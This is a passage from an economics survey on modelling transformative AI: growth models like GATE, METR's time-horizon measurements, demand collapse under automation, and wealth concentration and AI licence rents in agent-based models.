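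2. Research makes chips and software more efficient. Both follow an idea-production equation with money in place of researchers, and progress slows as efficiency approaches a physical limit.
3. The stock of computing power, multiplied by the efficiency of software, gives "effective compute". Better software improves every existing chip, but better chip designs improve only new ones. About 30 per cent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and expanding it quickly costs disproportionately more.
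4. The planner splits effective compute between training AI systems and running them. More training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more running capacity provides more "digital workers" for each task.
5. The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, from a starting threshold until AI can do everything.
6. People and digital workers complete the tasks, which combine with other capital to produce output. The planner then has more to invest, and the cycle continues.

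As an example of step 5, suppose that AI already does 10 per cent of tasks, the threshold is 10^30 operations and full automation requires 10^36. A system trained with 10^33 operations would be halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale and could do 55 per cent of tasks. The user can make the transition more sudden by narrowing this gap.

Steps 2 and 3 supply the computing power and algorithms that the K+S model lacks. Epoch AI designed this part so that other models could adopt it, and it would work without the planner. In an agent-based model, separate AI developers could each decide how much to spend on chips and research, and any of them could be wrong.

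The planner is a poor substitute for competing companies. In the basic version, it knows the whole future path of automation and invests accordingly. Optional settings let users make it uncertain about how far automation will go, or make it undervalue research, as real firms would because they capture only part of the benefit. But the model still does not calculate prices, wages or interest rates, and it has no competing companies, so it cannot show, for example, one company overinvesting for fear of falling behind another.

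AI also does not do research in GATE. A given sum buys the same amount of research whether people or AI systems carry it out, unless the user changes the returns to spending. Technology outside chips and software stays constant. Epoch AI explains that letting it improve would, under many settings, make future consumption infinite, so the planner could not calculate the best plan. An agent-based model avoids this problem because its agents never add up consumption over an infinite future. It would still need physical limits to stop output from growing without bound, and those in steps 2 and 3 are a reasonable start.

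The weakest part of GATE is step 5, as the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin argue in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They see little justification for the assumed curve from computing power to automation, even though everything else depends on it. They also object that the model uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, including trimming hedges and driving buses. With its default settings, GATE projected world growth of 23 per cent in 2027. Both economists put the chance of that at about one in a thousand.

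Epoch AI acknowledges several of these problems. GATE does not distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones, and it leaves out the data needed to train AI. A modeller who borrows from GATE should therefore keep its equations for computing power and software but replace its automation curve with separate assumptions for different kinds of task.

### How fast AI is improving

The independent evaluator METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, this horizon doubled about every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities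 were still improving exponentially.

A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold each year. Entering this figure as an eightfold rise in output per worker would be wrong. An AI that can finish ten-hour tasks is not necessarily ten times as productive as one that can finish one-hour tasks, and its owner may have few tasks that long. Time horizons are more useful for deciding when AI becomes able to do each task in a production list.

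The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

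AI models are also weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

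Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he compares the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time with extrapolations from METR's measure. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times the actual ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. At OpenAI, the actual length also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If this gap persists, a model based on benchmark results would show research being automated far too early.

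Even so, AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews and internal data from the company. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

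According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. When models from all developers are included, the figure is only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

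The speed of progress can double even if λ is not greater than β, because in the idea-production equation a single large increase in research effort also raises growth for a while. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort doubles the growth rate, but the rate then falls if progress gets harder and effort stops rising. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees grounds to expect recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops better AI. He emphasises that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. However, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot use the assessment to estimate λ and β. A modeller should therefore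 run simulations with values of λ/β both above and below 1.

### What slows adoption

Fast progress inside an AI company may have little immediate effect on the rest of the economy. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

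Physical investment takes time too. Epoch AI cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for chip factories. Fradkin points to housing and clinical trials as parts of the economy that would be hard to expand quickly. Benzell adds that for world output to grow by more than 20 per cent in a year, industries have to grow that much on average, and that average includes industries such as mining ore by hand.

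These arguments are consistent with METR's findings about Anthropic, because an AI company can adopt its own product faster than almost anyone else, and much of its research is software work that needs no new buildings. The disagreement is about how long the rest of the economy will take to follow. AI could eventually shorten some of the delays, for instance by designing factories or training staff, but modelers should not assume that the delays disappear as soon as AI becomes capable enough.

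The K+S model has an advantage over GATE here because it separates invention from adoption. Its firms see only some of the available machines, sometimes cannot afford them, and buy them at different times. A modeller could add a delay between buying a machine and using it fully, with longer delays in hospitals than in software companies. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, these delays will affect GDP over the next few years more than any change to the research equation would.

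### An innovation block for transformative AI

A repaired model could keep the K+S model's chance discoveries but would need a new source of inventions. AI developers would be separate firms that buy chips, hire researchers and sell AI services. Each period, they would divide their computing power among serving customers, training new systems and doing research.

Research effort would combine several tasks, as production does in the previous section. These might include writing code, running experiments, judging results and choosing what to try next. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were low, the people who choose research directions would limit progress, however much code AI could write. That limit would disappear if AI could also choose research directions.

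The idea-production equation would then determine how many improvements a developer can expect in each period, and chance would determine the actual number. If each improvement makes software 5 per cent more efficient, one improvement a month raises efficiency by 80 per cent in a year, and four a month raise it about tenfold. Growth would accelerate because developers were doing more research, and a user of the model could trace the extra research to cheaper chips, better AI or higher spending. Chips, software and other machines would each need their own values of λ and β and their own physical limits.

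Such a model would also need short periods. If software improves tenfold in a year, a firm that makes decisions once a year will rely on badly outdated information. Monthly periods would help, but the modeller would have to convert all the existing rules. For example, a payback limit of three years would become 36 periods, and a maximum machine age of 20 years would become 240 periods.

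## Wages, spending and demand when few people work

Better machines and faster research raise what an economy can produce, but firms in the K+S model base production on how much they expect to sell. Their customers' only income is wages and unemployment benefits. If the economy needs few workers, demand could therefore fall short of what it can produce, depending on who receives the income that used to be wages and what they do with it.

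### How households earn and spend in the K+S model

Dosi and colleagues calculate total consumption as:

C = wL + φw(N − L)

Here w is the wage, L is the number of people in work, N is the labour force and φ is unemployment benefit as a share of the wage (40 per cent in the main version). Households spend everything they receive. Profits do not appear in the equation because firms keep them, after tax, to pay for production and machines.

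With a mark-up of m on the wage cost of a unit, the price of the consumer good is:

p = (1 + m) × w/A

Suppose the labour force is 1,500 people, of whom 150 work for machine makers. The wage is 100, each production worker makes 100 units and the mark-up is 20 per cent, so a unit costs 1 to make and sells for 1.20. If 1,300 people have jobs and 200 do not, households receive 138,000 and buy 115,000 units. Making those units takes 1,150 workers, and the 150 at the machine makers bring total employment to 1,300.

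Suppose output per worker doubles while the wage stays the same. Firms at first lay people off, because they need half as many workers for the output they had planned. But the cost of a unit falls to 0.50 and its price to 0.60. Once firms have adjusted to the higher sales at this price, households with the same total income as before buy 230,000 units, which again takes 1,150 workers. If the wage also doubled, as it does in the simulations, the price would stay at 1.20 and incomes would double, so employment would still return to 1,150.

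The general formula for the employment rate, e, is:

e = [φ/(1+m) + k] / [1 − (1−φ)/(1+m)]

where k is the share of the labour force that works for machine makers. This is a simplified calculation from the model's rules, not a result that Dosi and colleagues publish. It ignores taxes on wages and changes in stocks of unsold goods, and it holds k constant. Neither the wage nor productivity appears in it, because a rise in A cuts the price by as much as it cuts the labour needed per unit. So higher productivity alone, however high, puts nobody out of work for long.

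A higher mark-up does. The table keeps benefits at 40 per cent of the wage and k at 10 per cent.

| Mark-up | Production workers' share of the price | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 87% |
| 50% | 67% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% | 43% |
| 200% | 33% | 29% |

If firms in the example had kept the price at 1.20 and not raised wages when productivity doubled, their mark-up would have risen from 20 to 140 per cent. Employment would have fallen to 36 per cent, and output would have fallen by a third, even though each worker could produce twice as much.

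The mark-up in this calculation can stand for any part of the price that production workers do not receive, including a licence fee for an AI system. Automation therefore reduces employment here much more when the owners of firms or AI systems keep the savings than when competition makes firms pass them on to customers.

A user could imitate the first case by imposing a large mark-up, but the K+S model would not generate one itself. Its firms adjust their mark-ups only slightly as they gain or lose customers. A firm that doubled its market share in one period would raise a 20 per cent mark-up to 20.8 per cent.

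### What the published experiments show

When Dosi and colleagues varied the opportunities for invention, average unemployment was 13.6 per cent with poor opportunities, 10.7 per cent in the main version and 10.3 per cent with rich ones. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The formula implies that faster technical progress does not raise unemployment, and these results are consistent with that.

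Changing taxes and benefits had a far larger effect. The last column below comes from the formula, with a mark-up of 20 per cent and a k of 10 per cent.

| Benefit, as a share of the wage | Tax rate | Unemployment in the simulations | Unemployment from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 88.7% | 40% |
| 20% | 5% | 19.5% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 10.7% | 13% |
| 60% | 15% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 6.0% | 8% |
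| 100% | 25% | 5.5% | 7% |

The formula comes within three percentage points of the simulations in every case with benefits. This suggests that it captures the main mechanism, but the support is weaker than it looks because the mark-up and k are illustrative values.

The formula fails badly without benefits because it holds k, the share of the labour force working for machine makers, constant. When sales fall, firms order fewer machines, machine makers lay off staff, and sales fall again. Benefits stop this spiral because people who lose their jobs still spend something. With φ at zero, the formula reduces to e = k(1+m)/m, so at a 20 per cent mark-up every job at a machine maker supports six jobs in total, including itself. If only 2 per cent of the labour force still worked for machine makers, employment would be 12 per cent, close to the 11 per cent in the simulations.

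In simulations by Dosi and colleagues, better technology did not make up for a lack of benefits. With rich technological opportunities and very capable researchers but no taxes or benefits, unemployment was still 79 per cent. Growth was 1.1 per cent per period, about a third of the rate with the same opportunities and the usual benefits, partly because firms with low sales spend little on research.

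In all of these experiments, production workers received a nearly constant share of the price of each unit, which transformative AI would probably change. The results are therefore not evidence about automation. The 89 per cent unemployment came from removing income support in an economy with the main version's technology, and the flat unemployment across the innovation experiments does not show that unemployment would stay flat under transformative AI. In Eurace, where machines can replace factory workers, faster progress did eventually cause mass unemployment.

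The fiscal experiments also leave out two problems that would matter if few people worked. The labour supply is fixed, so nobody stops looking for work even when the benefit equals the wage. Dosi and colleagues also describe no rule for balancing the government's budget. A 10 per cent tax on wages and profits would raise almost twice the cost of benefits at a 20 per cent mark-up, but only a third of the cost at a 100 per cent mark-up, when there would be more people to support and fewer wages to tax.

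### The case for a collapse in demand

Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, asks who will buy the extra output if AI automates most labour and the wage share collapses. If firms expect weak demand, they may stop investing, and the economy could shrink even as its potential output grows. Growth models rarely allow for this. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, observed that most models of AI and growth were supply-driven, and added a demand constraint to one of them.

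Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition keeps firms from holding back on automation even if they foresee the fall in demand. In their model, a firm that automates a task keeps all of the cost saving but shares the loss of its former worker's spending with the other firms in the industry.

Under Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative settings, an industry has seven firms and a wage of 1. AI does a task for 0.30, so automating it saves 0.70. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income from other sources, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. The firm that automated the task bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and the firm stops when the extra difficulty outweighs its own gain.

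On these numbers, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks. Their combined profits would be highest at 35 per cent, where automation would add about 6 per cent of the original wage bill to profits, compared with less than 2 per cent at 65 per cent. No firm gains by stopping early, because its rivals' layoffs would reduce its sales anyway. A basic income raises every firm's sales but leaves this incentive unchanged. A tax of 0.30 per automated task, equal to the loss each firm imposes on the other six, would reduce automation to 35 per cent.

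The K+S model has the same gap in incentives, because each of its 200 consumer-goods firms replaces machines without considering how the layoffs affect the other firms' sales. It differs in that firms pass on most of their savings as lower prices, which restores demand.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not show that output would collapse. In their basic model, every firm produces the same amount however much it automates, and weaker demand lowers the price until everything sells, so firms lose money but output does not fall. The model covers a single industry and does not trace what owners do with the money they don't spend there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, a combination that would be hard to explain otherwise.

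*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a model in which total output falls. The economy has workers, who spend all their wages, and capitalists, who own the machines and value wealth for its own sake. Automation moves income from workers to capitalists, so consumption falls unless something offsets it. Firms then have less reason to invest, even though better technology is available.

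In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent. If the central bank maintains full employment, output eventually rises by 10 per cent. If it instead holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant, capitalists' total income stays the same. Because that income is now a larger share of output, output must fall to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of about 7 per cent. By the same calculation, a capital share of 80 per cent would halve output. That share is far outside the range they studied, and the calculation assumes that the central bank would not cut interest rates during a depression.

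They stress that they are not predicting a slump. Lower interest rates can prevent one, but there are two complications. Early on, firms may need fewer workers at the existing wage, so full employment requires lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank faces inflation and a weak labour market at once. Later, after the initial burst of investment, full employment may require an interest rate below zero, which the central bank cannot set.

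### What could replace workers' spending

Income that workers lose goes to other people, and demand falls only if those people don't spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes that the government spends. Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes a similar argument from the financial firm Citadel. Citadel argues that AI would depress demand for a long time only if adoption accelerated, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did not respond, investment absorbed almost none of the income and computing power grew without constraint.

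Transformative AI meets the condition about labour by definition. That condition may not be necessary for a slump, since Fornaro and Wolf get one from a three-point shift in income shares. The dispute is therefore mainly about spending by owners, governments and investors. The employment formula gives a rough idea of how much they would have to spend.

Profits here mean sales of consumer goods minus production wages. If owners spend a share s of these profits on consumer goods, the effect on jobs is the same as cutting the mark-up from m to m(1−s). The table starts from a mark-up of 100 per cent and changes one thing at a time.

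| Change | Employment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Owners spend 18% of profits | 48% |
| Unemployment benefit rises from 40% to 100% of the wage | 60% |
| Owners spend 80% of profits | 87% |
| Government takes 80% of profits and pays everyone in the labour force an equal share | 87% |
| Machine makers employ 41% of the labour force instead of 10% | 87% |

Owners could in principle replace all the missing demand, but they would have to spend 80 per cent of their profits, which is a large share. Fornaro and Wolf assume that capitalists raise their annual spending by 1 per cent of any increase in their wealth. At the 5.5 per cent return they also assume, a permanent extra profit of $55,000 a year is worth about $1 million, so an owner would spend $10,000 more a year. That is 18 per cent of the extra profit, which, as the table shows, would replace little of the missing demand. The conversion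 is rough, and owners might behave differently if profits grew many times over, but it suggests that they would not choose to spend enough to replace the missing demand.

A government could do more by taxing profits at 80 per cent and sharing the money equally, which would give each person about 61 per cent of the wage. Employment would be the same if owners kept the money and spent it themselves, but they would then receive 40 per cent of all consumer goods. Workers can therefore become much poorer without any fall in demand, and a model that reports only output and employment would not show this.

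Fornaro and Wolf prefer to subsidise employment, because a subsidy lowers firms' labour costs and inflation as well as supporting workers' incomes. A subsidy would work less well near full automation. In their model, labour's share of income is (1−J)/(1−z), where J is the share of tasks that machines do and z is the subsidy rate. With 95 per cent of tasks automated, raising labour's share back to 60 per cent would take a subsidy of about 92 per cent of the wage. They assume a subsidy too small to change which tasks firms automate, but one this large would probably make people cheaper than machines again.

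In the formula, investment would have to expand from 10 to 41 per cent of the labour force. Investment is also a poor substitute for wages if machines build the machines, because orders for new machines then create sales and profits but hardly any jobs, so k falls towards zero. An economy could keep growing this way, with owners investing most of their income and consuming the rest, while almost nobody earned a wage. Purchases by AI systems could add to sales in the same way. In the K+S model, every sale requires labour, so a shortage of customers and a shortage of jobs always occur together. Once production needs no labour, a model has to track them separately.

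Owners also have to be able to afford that much investment. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI systems save enough to maintain the existing ones and continue automating without workers' savings.

For example, suppose that physical capital receives a third of national income and the rest is split between people and AI systems. The owners of capital and AI systems save 30 per cent of their income, and continued automation requires investment worth 25 per cent of output. If half of the remaining two-thirds goes to AI systems, owners receive two-thirds of all income and save 20 per cent of output, so the other 5 per cent must come from someone else. If four-fifths goes to AI systems, owners save 26 per cent of output, which covers the investment. Edhan and Hellman show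 that this shift in income can be enough to let automation finance itself even when further automation lowers output.

The high savings that weaken consumer demand could thus also finance more machines. But Edhan and Hellman ask only whether the money is available, not whether the machines' output would sell. In the K+S model, investment depends on workers' spending and not on their savings, because they have none. Models in which investment absorbs all saving, such as Wossnig's, rule out a shortfall in demand by assumption.

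### When output falls because people stop working

Automation could also reduce output even without a shortage of buyers. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy with a single firm, which is the only seller and the only employer. The firm has a fixed stock of capital that it can use either with workers or in a new technology that needs none. People do not work at all below a certain wage.

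The firm starts to automate only when automated capital becomes about as productive as an extra unit of capital used with workers. It then moves its capital to the new technology and soon employs nobody. With Barkan's settings, output falls from roughly 100 to 60. The firm still gains, because it saves about 44 in wages and loses only about 40 in output. Output recovers only when automated capital is about twice as productive as when the switch began.

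The firm still sells everything it makes. Output is lower because its former workers have stopped producing and won't accept the low wage at which it would rehire them. This result depends on one dominant firm and no new investment, and Barkan notes that output doesn't fall in some settings. Rapid investment of the kind Korinek and Suh describe would also shorten the fall.

The distinction matters for policy. In the K+S model, paying people who have no work raises output because firms have idle capacity and lack customers. In Barkan's model, income that people receive whether or not they work raises the lowest wage they will accept, so a basic income could lead firms to replace them with machines sooner. A model with a fixed labour supply cannot show this effect. The effect would matter less as machines became able to do nearly everything, because the lost human work would be a shrinking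 share of what the economy could produce.

### Borrowing to build AI

Investment in AI could hide weak consumer demand for years, especially if companies borrow to fund it. A company that borrows to build a data centre pays construction workers and chip makers now and repays its lenders later. In the employment formula with a 100 per cent mark-up, raising the share of the labour force that builds machines from 10 to 25 per cent raises employment from 43 to 64 per cent, because the new workers also spend their wages. If construction then slows until only 5 per cent of the labour force builds machines, employment falls to 36 per cent, lower than before the boom.

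Fornaro and Wolf's model produces a milder version of this sequence, without debt, when the central bank maintains full employment. Investment rises as firms install the new technology and then subsides. Workers eventually consume more than they did at the start, but the central bank has to keep interest rates below their original level to sustain demand.

Debt makes the downturn harder to escape. Suppose an AI company borrows 100 at 5 per cent interest to buy chips that last five years. To repay the loan, it needs to earn about 23 a year after paying for electricity and staff. Its customers are other businesses, many of which sell to households. If those businesses use AI to cut their wage bills but keep their prices high, households buy less, and the businesses may no longer be able to pay for the AI. Each loan can look sound on its own because no lender sees how the borrower's success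 will affect other borrowers' customers.

The K+S model contains part of this mechanism, because it limits a firm's debt to twice its sales. A firm with sales of 100 and debts of 180 can borrow another 20, but if its sales drop to 80, its limit drops to 160 and it can't borrow any more. The firm then stops ordering machines, and machine makers cut jobs. But the 2009 version has no banks, so lenders' losses cannot spread to other borrowers.

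Dosi, Fagiolo and colleagues (2013), in *Income distribution, credit and fiscal policies in an agent-based Keynesian model*, added banks, a monetary authority and credit cycles of the kind the economist Hyman Minsky described, in which firms borrow in good times and later struggle to repay. In this version of the model, fiscal policy has larger effects when more income goes to profits. Raising interest rates above a certain threshold increased unemployment and made crises more frequent, but changing them below that threshold had no detectable effect. If the same held during an AI slump, cutting rates that were already below the threshold would do little, and the recovery would depend on government spending.

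Households can run into borrowing limits too. Roventini, Napoletano and colleagues (2017) found in *Inequality, Redistributive Policies and Multiplier Dynamics in an Agent-based Model* that a rise in inequality caused lasting falls in total income, partly because more households could not get credit. Displaced workers might keep spending for a while from savings or loans, so demand could look healthy in the first years of automation and then weaken suddenly.

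A model of transformative AI therefore needs to record who lends to AI companies, what income the lenders expect will repay the loans, and what happens to them if that income does not arrive. Agent-based models with balance sheets are well suited to this. In Eurace, for example, losses on AI loans could reduce banks' capital and lead them to lend less, even to firms that had never bought an AI system.

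## Who owns the machines: a model run to near-complete automation

A model with balance sheets can show who owns an AI company as well as who lends to it. Ownership matters more as wages shrink, because households then live on what they own or on what the government pays them.

Most people have some labour to sell, so wages spread income fairly widely, but wealth is much more concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate, typically people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house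 would gain little value from automation.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show how automation makes these differences count for more. In their framework, inequality depends on how unevenly people hold each input to production, weighted by the square of that input's share of national income. If wages are 60 per cent of income and capital receives the rest, differences in earning ability have a weight of 0.36 and differences in capital a weight of 0.16. If the wage share falls to zero, the weights become 0 and 1. (The full formula also allows for the fact that people with valuable skills tend to own more capital.)

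Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after that. The rich save more and earn higher returns, partly because some of the best investments are open only to large investors. In the past, the widening partly corrected itself because more machines per worker raised wages and lowered the return on each machine, but this correction ends once machines can run without workers.

### Ownership in the K+S model

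Households in the K+S model own nothing. They live on the market wage or the unemployment benefit, and firms keep their profits. Under Dosi and colleagues' rules, even new firms start with machines and money that did not come from households.

The model has only two possible incomes, the wage and the unemployment benefit. At the main version's unemployment rate of 10.7 per cent and a benefit of 40 per cent of the wage, the income Gini is about 0.06. The Gini would be zero if the benefit equalled the wage, however large profits were. Raising mark-ups to imitate powerful AI companies would reduce sales and jobs, but it would not make anyone in the model rich.

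### How Wossnig's model works

Wossnig's model tracks ownership until automation is nearly complete. Each run has 2,000 households and lasts 600 periods. The depreciation rates suggest that each period is a year. Households, firms, the government and the rest of the world each have a balance sheet. The business sector is a single firm that holds all the capital, and the other three sectors own the firm. Most results are averages over 10 to 12 runs with different random seeds.

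The model comes in two versions. The simpler one has a single kind of machine, which ends up doing about 95 per cent of tasks. The fuller one divides production into two clusters, one pairing robots with the less skilled half of the workforce and the other pairing AI computing power with the more skilled half. Machines do half the tasks in each cluster at the start, and by the end they do about 95 per cent in the robot cluster and 99 per cent in the AI cluster.

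Wossnig sets the path of automation in advance as an S-shaped curve. If the curve's speed settings have their usual meaning, AI takes about 44 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total rise, and robots take about 88. The model reaches very high automation, but far more slowly than Korinek and colleagues' "extreme" scenario does.

Wealth becomes concentrated because some households earn better returns than others. The standard deviation of returns is 5 percentage points, and a household keeps 92 per cent of its advantage from one year to the next. A household whose return starts 5 points above the average is still about 2 points above it after ten years. Over the household's lifetime, this lucky start could nearly double its wealth relative to an average household's. Each year, new households with little wealth replace 2 per cent of households, which stops fortunes from growing for ever.

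In the simpler version with no government, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1 per cent of households own 24 per cent of household wealth. These figures depend heavily on how much returns differ:

| Standard deviation of returns | Wealth Gini | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% |

Wossnig chose 5 points to match research on household returns. The US wealth Gini that Trammell and Patel cite would fit 7 points better.

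Household wealth starts with a Gini of about 0.6, so in this version it ends up only slightly more concentrated. Trammell and Patel expect far greater concentration, partly because they think rich families will pass on most of their wealth and use trusts to stop their heirs from spending it. In Wossnig's model, by contrast, the households that replace the dead start out poor. To test Trammell and Patel's prediction, a modeller would have to let children inherit.

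### Taxing wealth and taxing income

Wossnig used the simpler version of the model to compare taxes. A 2 per cent annual wealth tax reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.15, and a 5 per cent tax reduces it no further. Even a 1 per cent tax reduces it to 0.19. A 30 per cent income tax that helps to fund a basic income leaves it at about 0.58.

The wealth tax works so well partly because households can pay it in shares, which the government accepts at book value, so nobody has to sell shares in a falling market. Over the centuries, the government comes to own most of the economy's capital. The Gini of 0.15 therefore measures only how evenly households share the capital they still own.

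The figure of 0.58 measures wealth, not income, so it also doesn't show that a basic income fails to help the poor. Someone who owns no shares but receives a generous basic income still counts as having no wealth. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on capital, paid out equally to everyone, reduces income inequality without changing who owns the capital. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital that they cannot sell, reduces inequality in both income and ownership.

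Wossnig allows for capital flight. For each percentage point of wealth tax, about 2 per cent of household shares move abroad, in line with research on how wealthy people have responded to such taxes. With a 5 per cent tax, 7.6 per cent of household wealth ends up offshore, and including it changes the Gini by only about 0.01.

Capital might move much faster in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could go anywhere, since they would not need local workers, and that investors can shift their capital by reinvesting their profits elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, reinvesting all profits in the other would leave twice as much there after about a decade, at a return of 5 per cent a year. At 100 per cent, it would take no more than a year. Past responses to wealth taxes may therefore be a poor guide to how investors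 would respond in an economy that grows this fast.

### The AI rent

The fuller version of the model adds the AI rent, a licence fee paid to the owner of the AI model. The fee is £25 of every £100 of value that the cognitive cluster adds, and cognitive workers and the owners of the computers share the other £75. Since the cluster produces about half of total output, the rent is about an eighth of output.

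Wossnig argues that competition will drive down the return on computers, because anyone can buy or rent similar chips, but that the owner of a leading AI model can keep charging more than the model costs to run. The figure of a quarter is illustrative, though loosely based on the mark-ups of American firms with valuable intellectual property. Wossnig acknowledges that the leading AI companies were losing money in June 2026, so the rent assumes they will make profits in the future.

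The main experiments describe a country such as Britain that buys its AI from abroad. The licence fee is a business cost, so it reduces the British firm's taxable profit, and the rent escapes corporate tax. Some other taxes do reach it:

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
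| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, shared among residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

These results are averages over only five random seeds, but Wossnig repeated the main comparisons with sixteen, and the foreign share varied by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

### How the rent becomes ownership

The foreign share rises because the owner of the AI uses its rent to buy shares in the British economy. If the capital stock is worth eight years of output, a rent of 13 per cent of output is enough to buy about 1.6 per cent of that stock each year. In the run without extra taxes, the foreign share climbs towards 80 per cent while AI spreads, then settles near 70 per cent.

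The foreign share of capital rises further if the rent grows with automation. When AI companies gain pricing power, the rent reaches a quarter of output and foreigners end up with 82 per cent of the capital. When AI also captures a growing share of production, foreigners end up with 95 to 99 per cent.

All these figures assume that the foreign owner reinvests the whole rent in Britain. The basic model requires this because it has no trade in goods. Wossnig added an option for the owner to take some of the rent home as goods. If the owner takes all of it, the foreign share falls to zero, but output falls by more than a quarter because less is left to invest. Wossnig's central assumption is that half the rent goes home. The foreign share can therefore range from zero to 70 per cent, at least if the rent stays at an eighth of output.

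If the owner lives in the country, the rent stays there but increases inequality among residents. The wealth Gini is 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owner is foreign. A country can therefore look more equal only because its biggest capital owner lives abroad. Growiec and colleagues add that the distribution of income within the country is the same whether the money goes to a foreign company or to an autonomous AI system.

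### Would the rent last?

Growiec and colleagues expect AI software's share of income to fall towards zero, possibly after a temporary surge. Software is easy to copy, so it soon becomes plentiful compared with the computers and robots it runs on. The scarce hardware then earns almost all the income. For example, suppose hardware and cognitive work have equal weights in production and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Hardware receives half of all income when the two are equally plentiful, but 91 per cent when cognitive work is ten times as plentiful.

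The two models therefore imply different tax policies. In Growiec and colleagues' analysis, a tax on AI use eventually raises almost nothing, so governments need to tax or share out the hardware. In Wossnig's, the hardware earns little, so the tax should fall on the AI model.

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about competition. Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes to production, which leaves little room for a permanent mark-up. Wossnig fixes the mark-up, so it lasts unless the user raises a separate setting for competition. At the highest setting, the rent disappears and the foreign share of capital falls towards zero, but the government then has no rent to tax. Wossnig suggests that free Chinese AI models may already be making the market more competitive. Neither model includes AI developers competing for customers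 and for a limited supply of chips, so neither can determine how large the rent would be.

### What the closure decides

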